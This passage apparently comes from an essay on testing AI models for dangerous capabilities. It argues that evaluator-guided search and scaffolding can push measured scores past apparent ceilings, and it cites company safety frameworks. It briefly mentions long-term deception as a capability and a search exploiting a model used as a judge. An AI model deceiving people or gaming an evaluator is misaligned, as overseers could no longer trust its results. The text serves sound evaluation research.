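Most laboratory work in biology and chemistry has no such evaluator, because experiments are slow and simulations may be incomplete or misleading. Persuasion depends on the reactions of real people, which are slow and expensive to measure. A language model could replace the audience, but a search might exploit the model, as in the guard puzzle. Long-term deception is even harder to practise, because a failed attempt may alert the people it was meant to fool.

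A program database probably adds less for these capabilities, so leaving it out of a test is a smaller error. But a tester without a good evaluator can't assume that everyone else lacks one. A well-equipped laboratory could supply the missing scores, and a better simulator could make a task searchable without any change to the model's weights.

Companies have recognised part of this problem in their safety frameworks, which set out how they test models for dangerous capabilities. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for testers to consider what a realistic attacker might gain from further training, expert prompting and scaffolding, which is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or repeated calls. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind similarly aimed to test models with suitable scaffolding, so that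 the results would also apply to systems people were likely to build with them. Both companies have since issued newer versions. These general requirements leave testers to decide how many attempts to allow and whether later attempts can build on earlier ones.

If a graded evaluator exists, a tester can add the simplest kind of search by storing the best attempt and asking the model to improve it. Running that search at several budgets would show whether the score is still rising. Adamczewski and Bloom propose a similar study of how the number of resolved conjectures grows with more attempts and larger budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is not a ceiling. A plateau is better evidence of a ceiling, but only for that method, since Oved and colleagues found that evolution could keep improving after repeated sampling had stalled.
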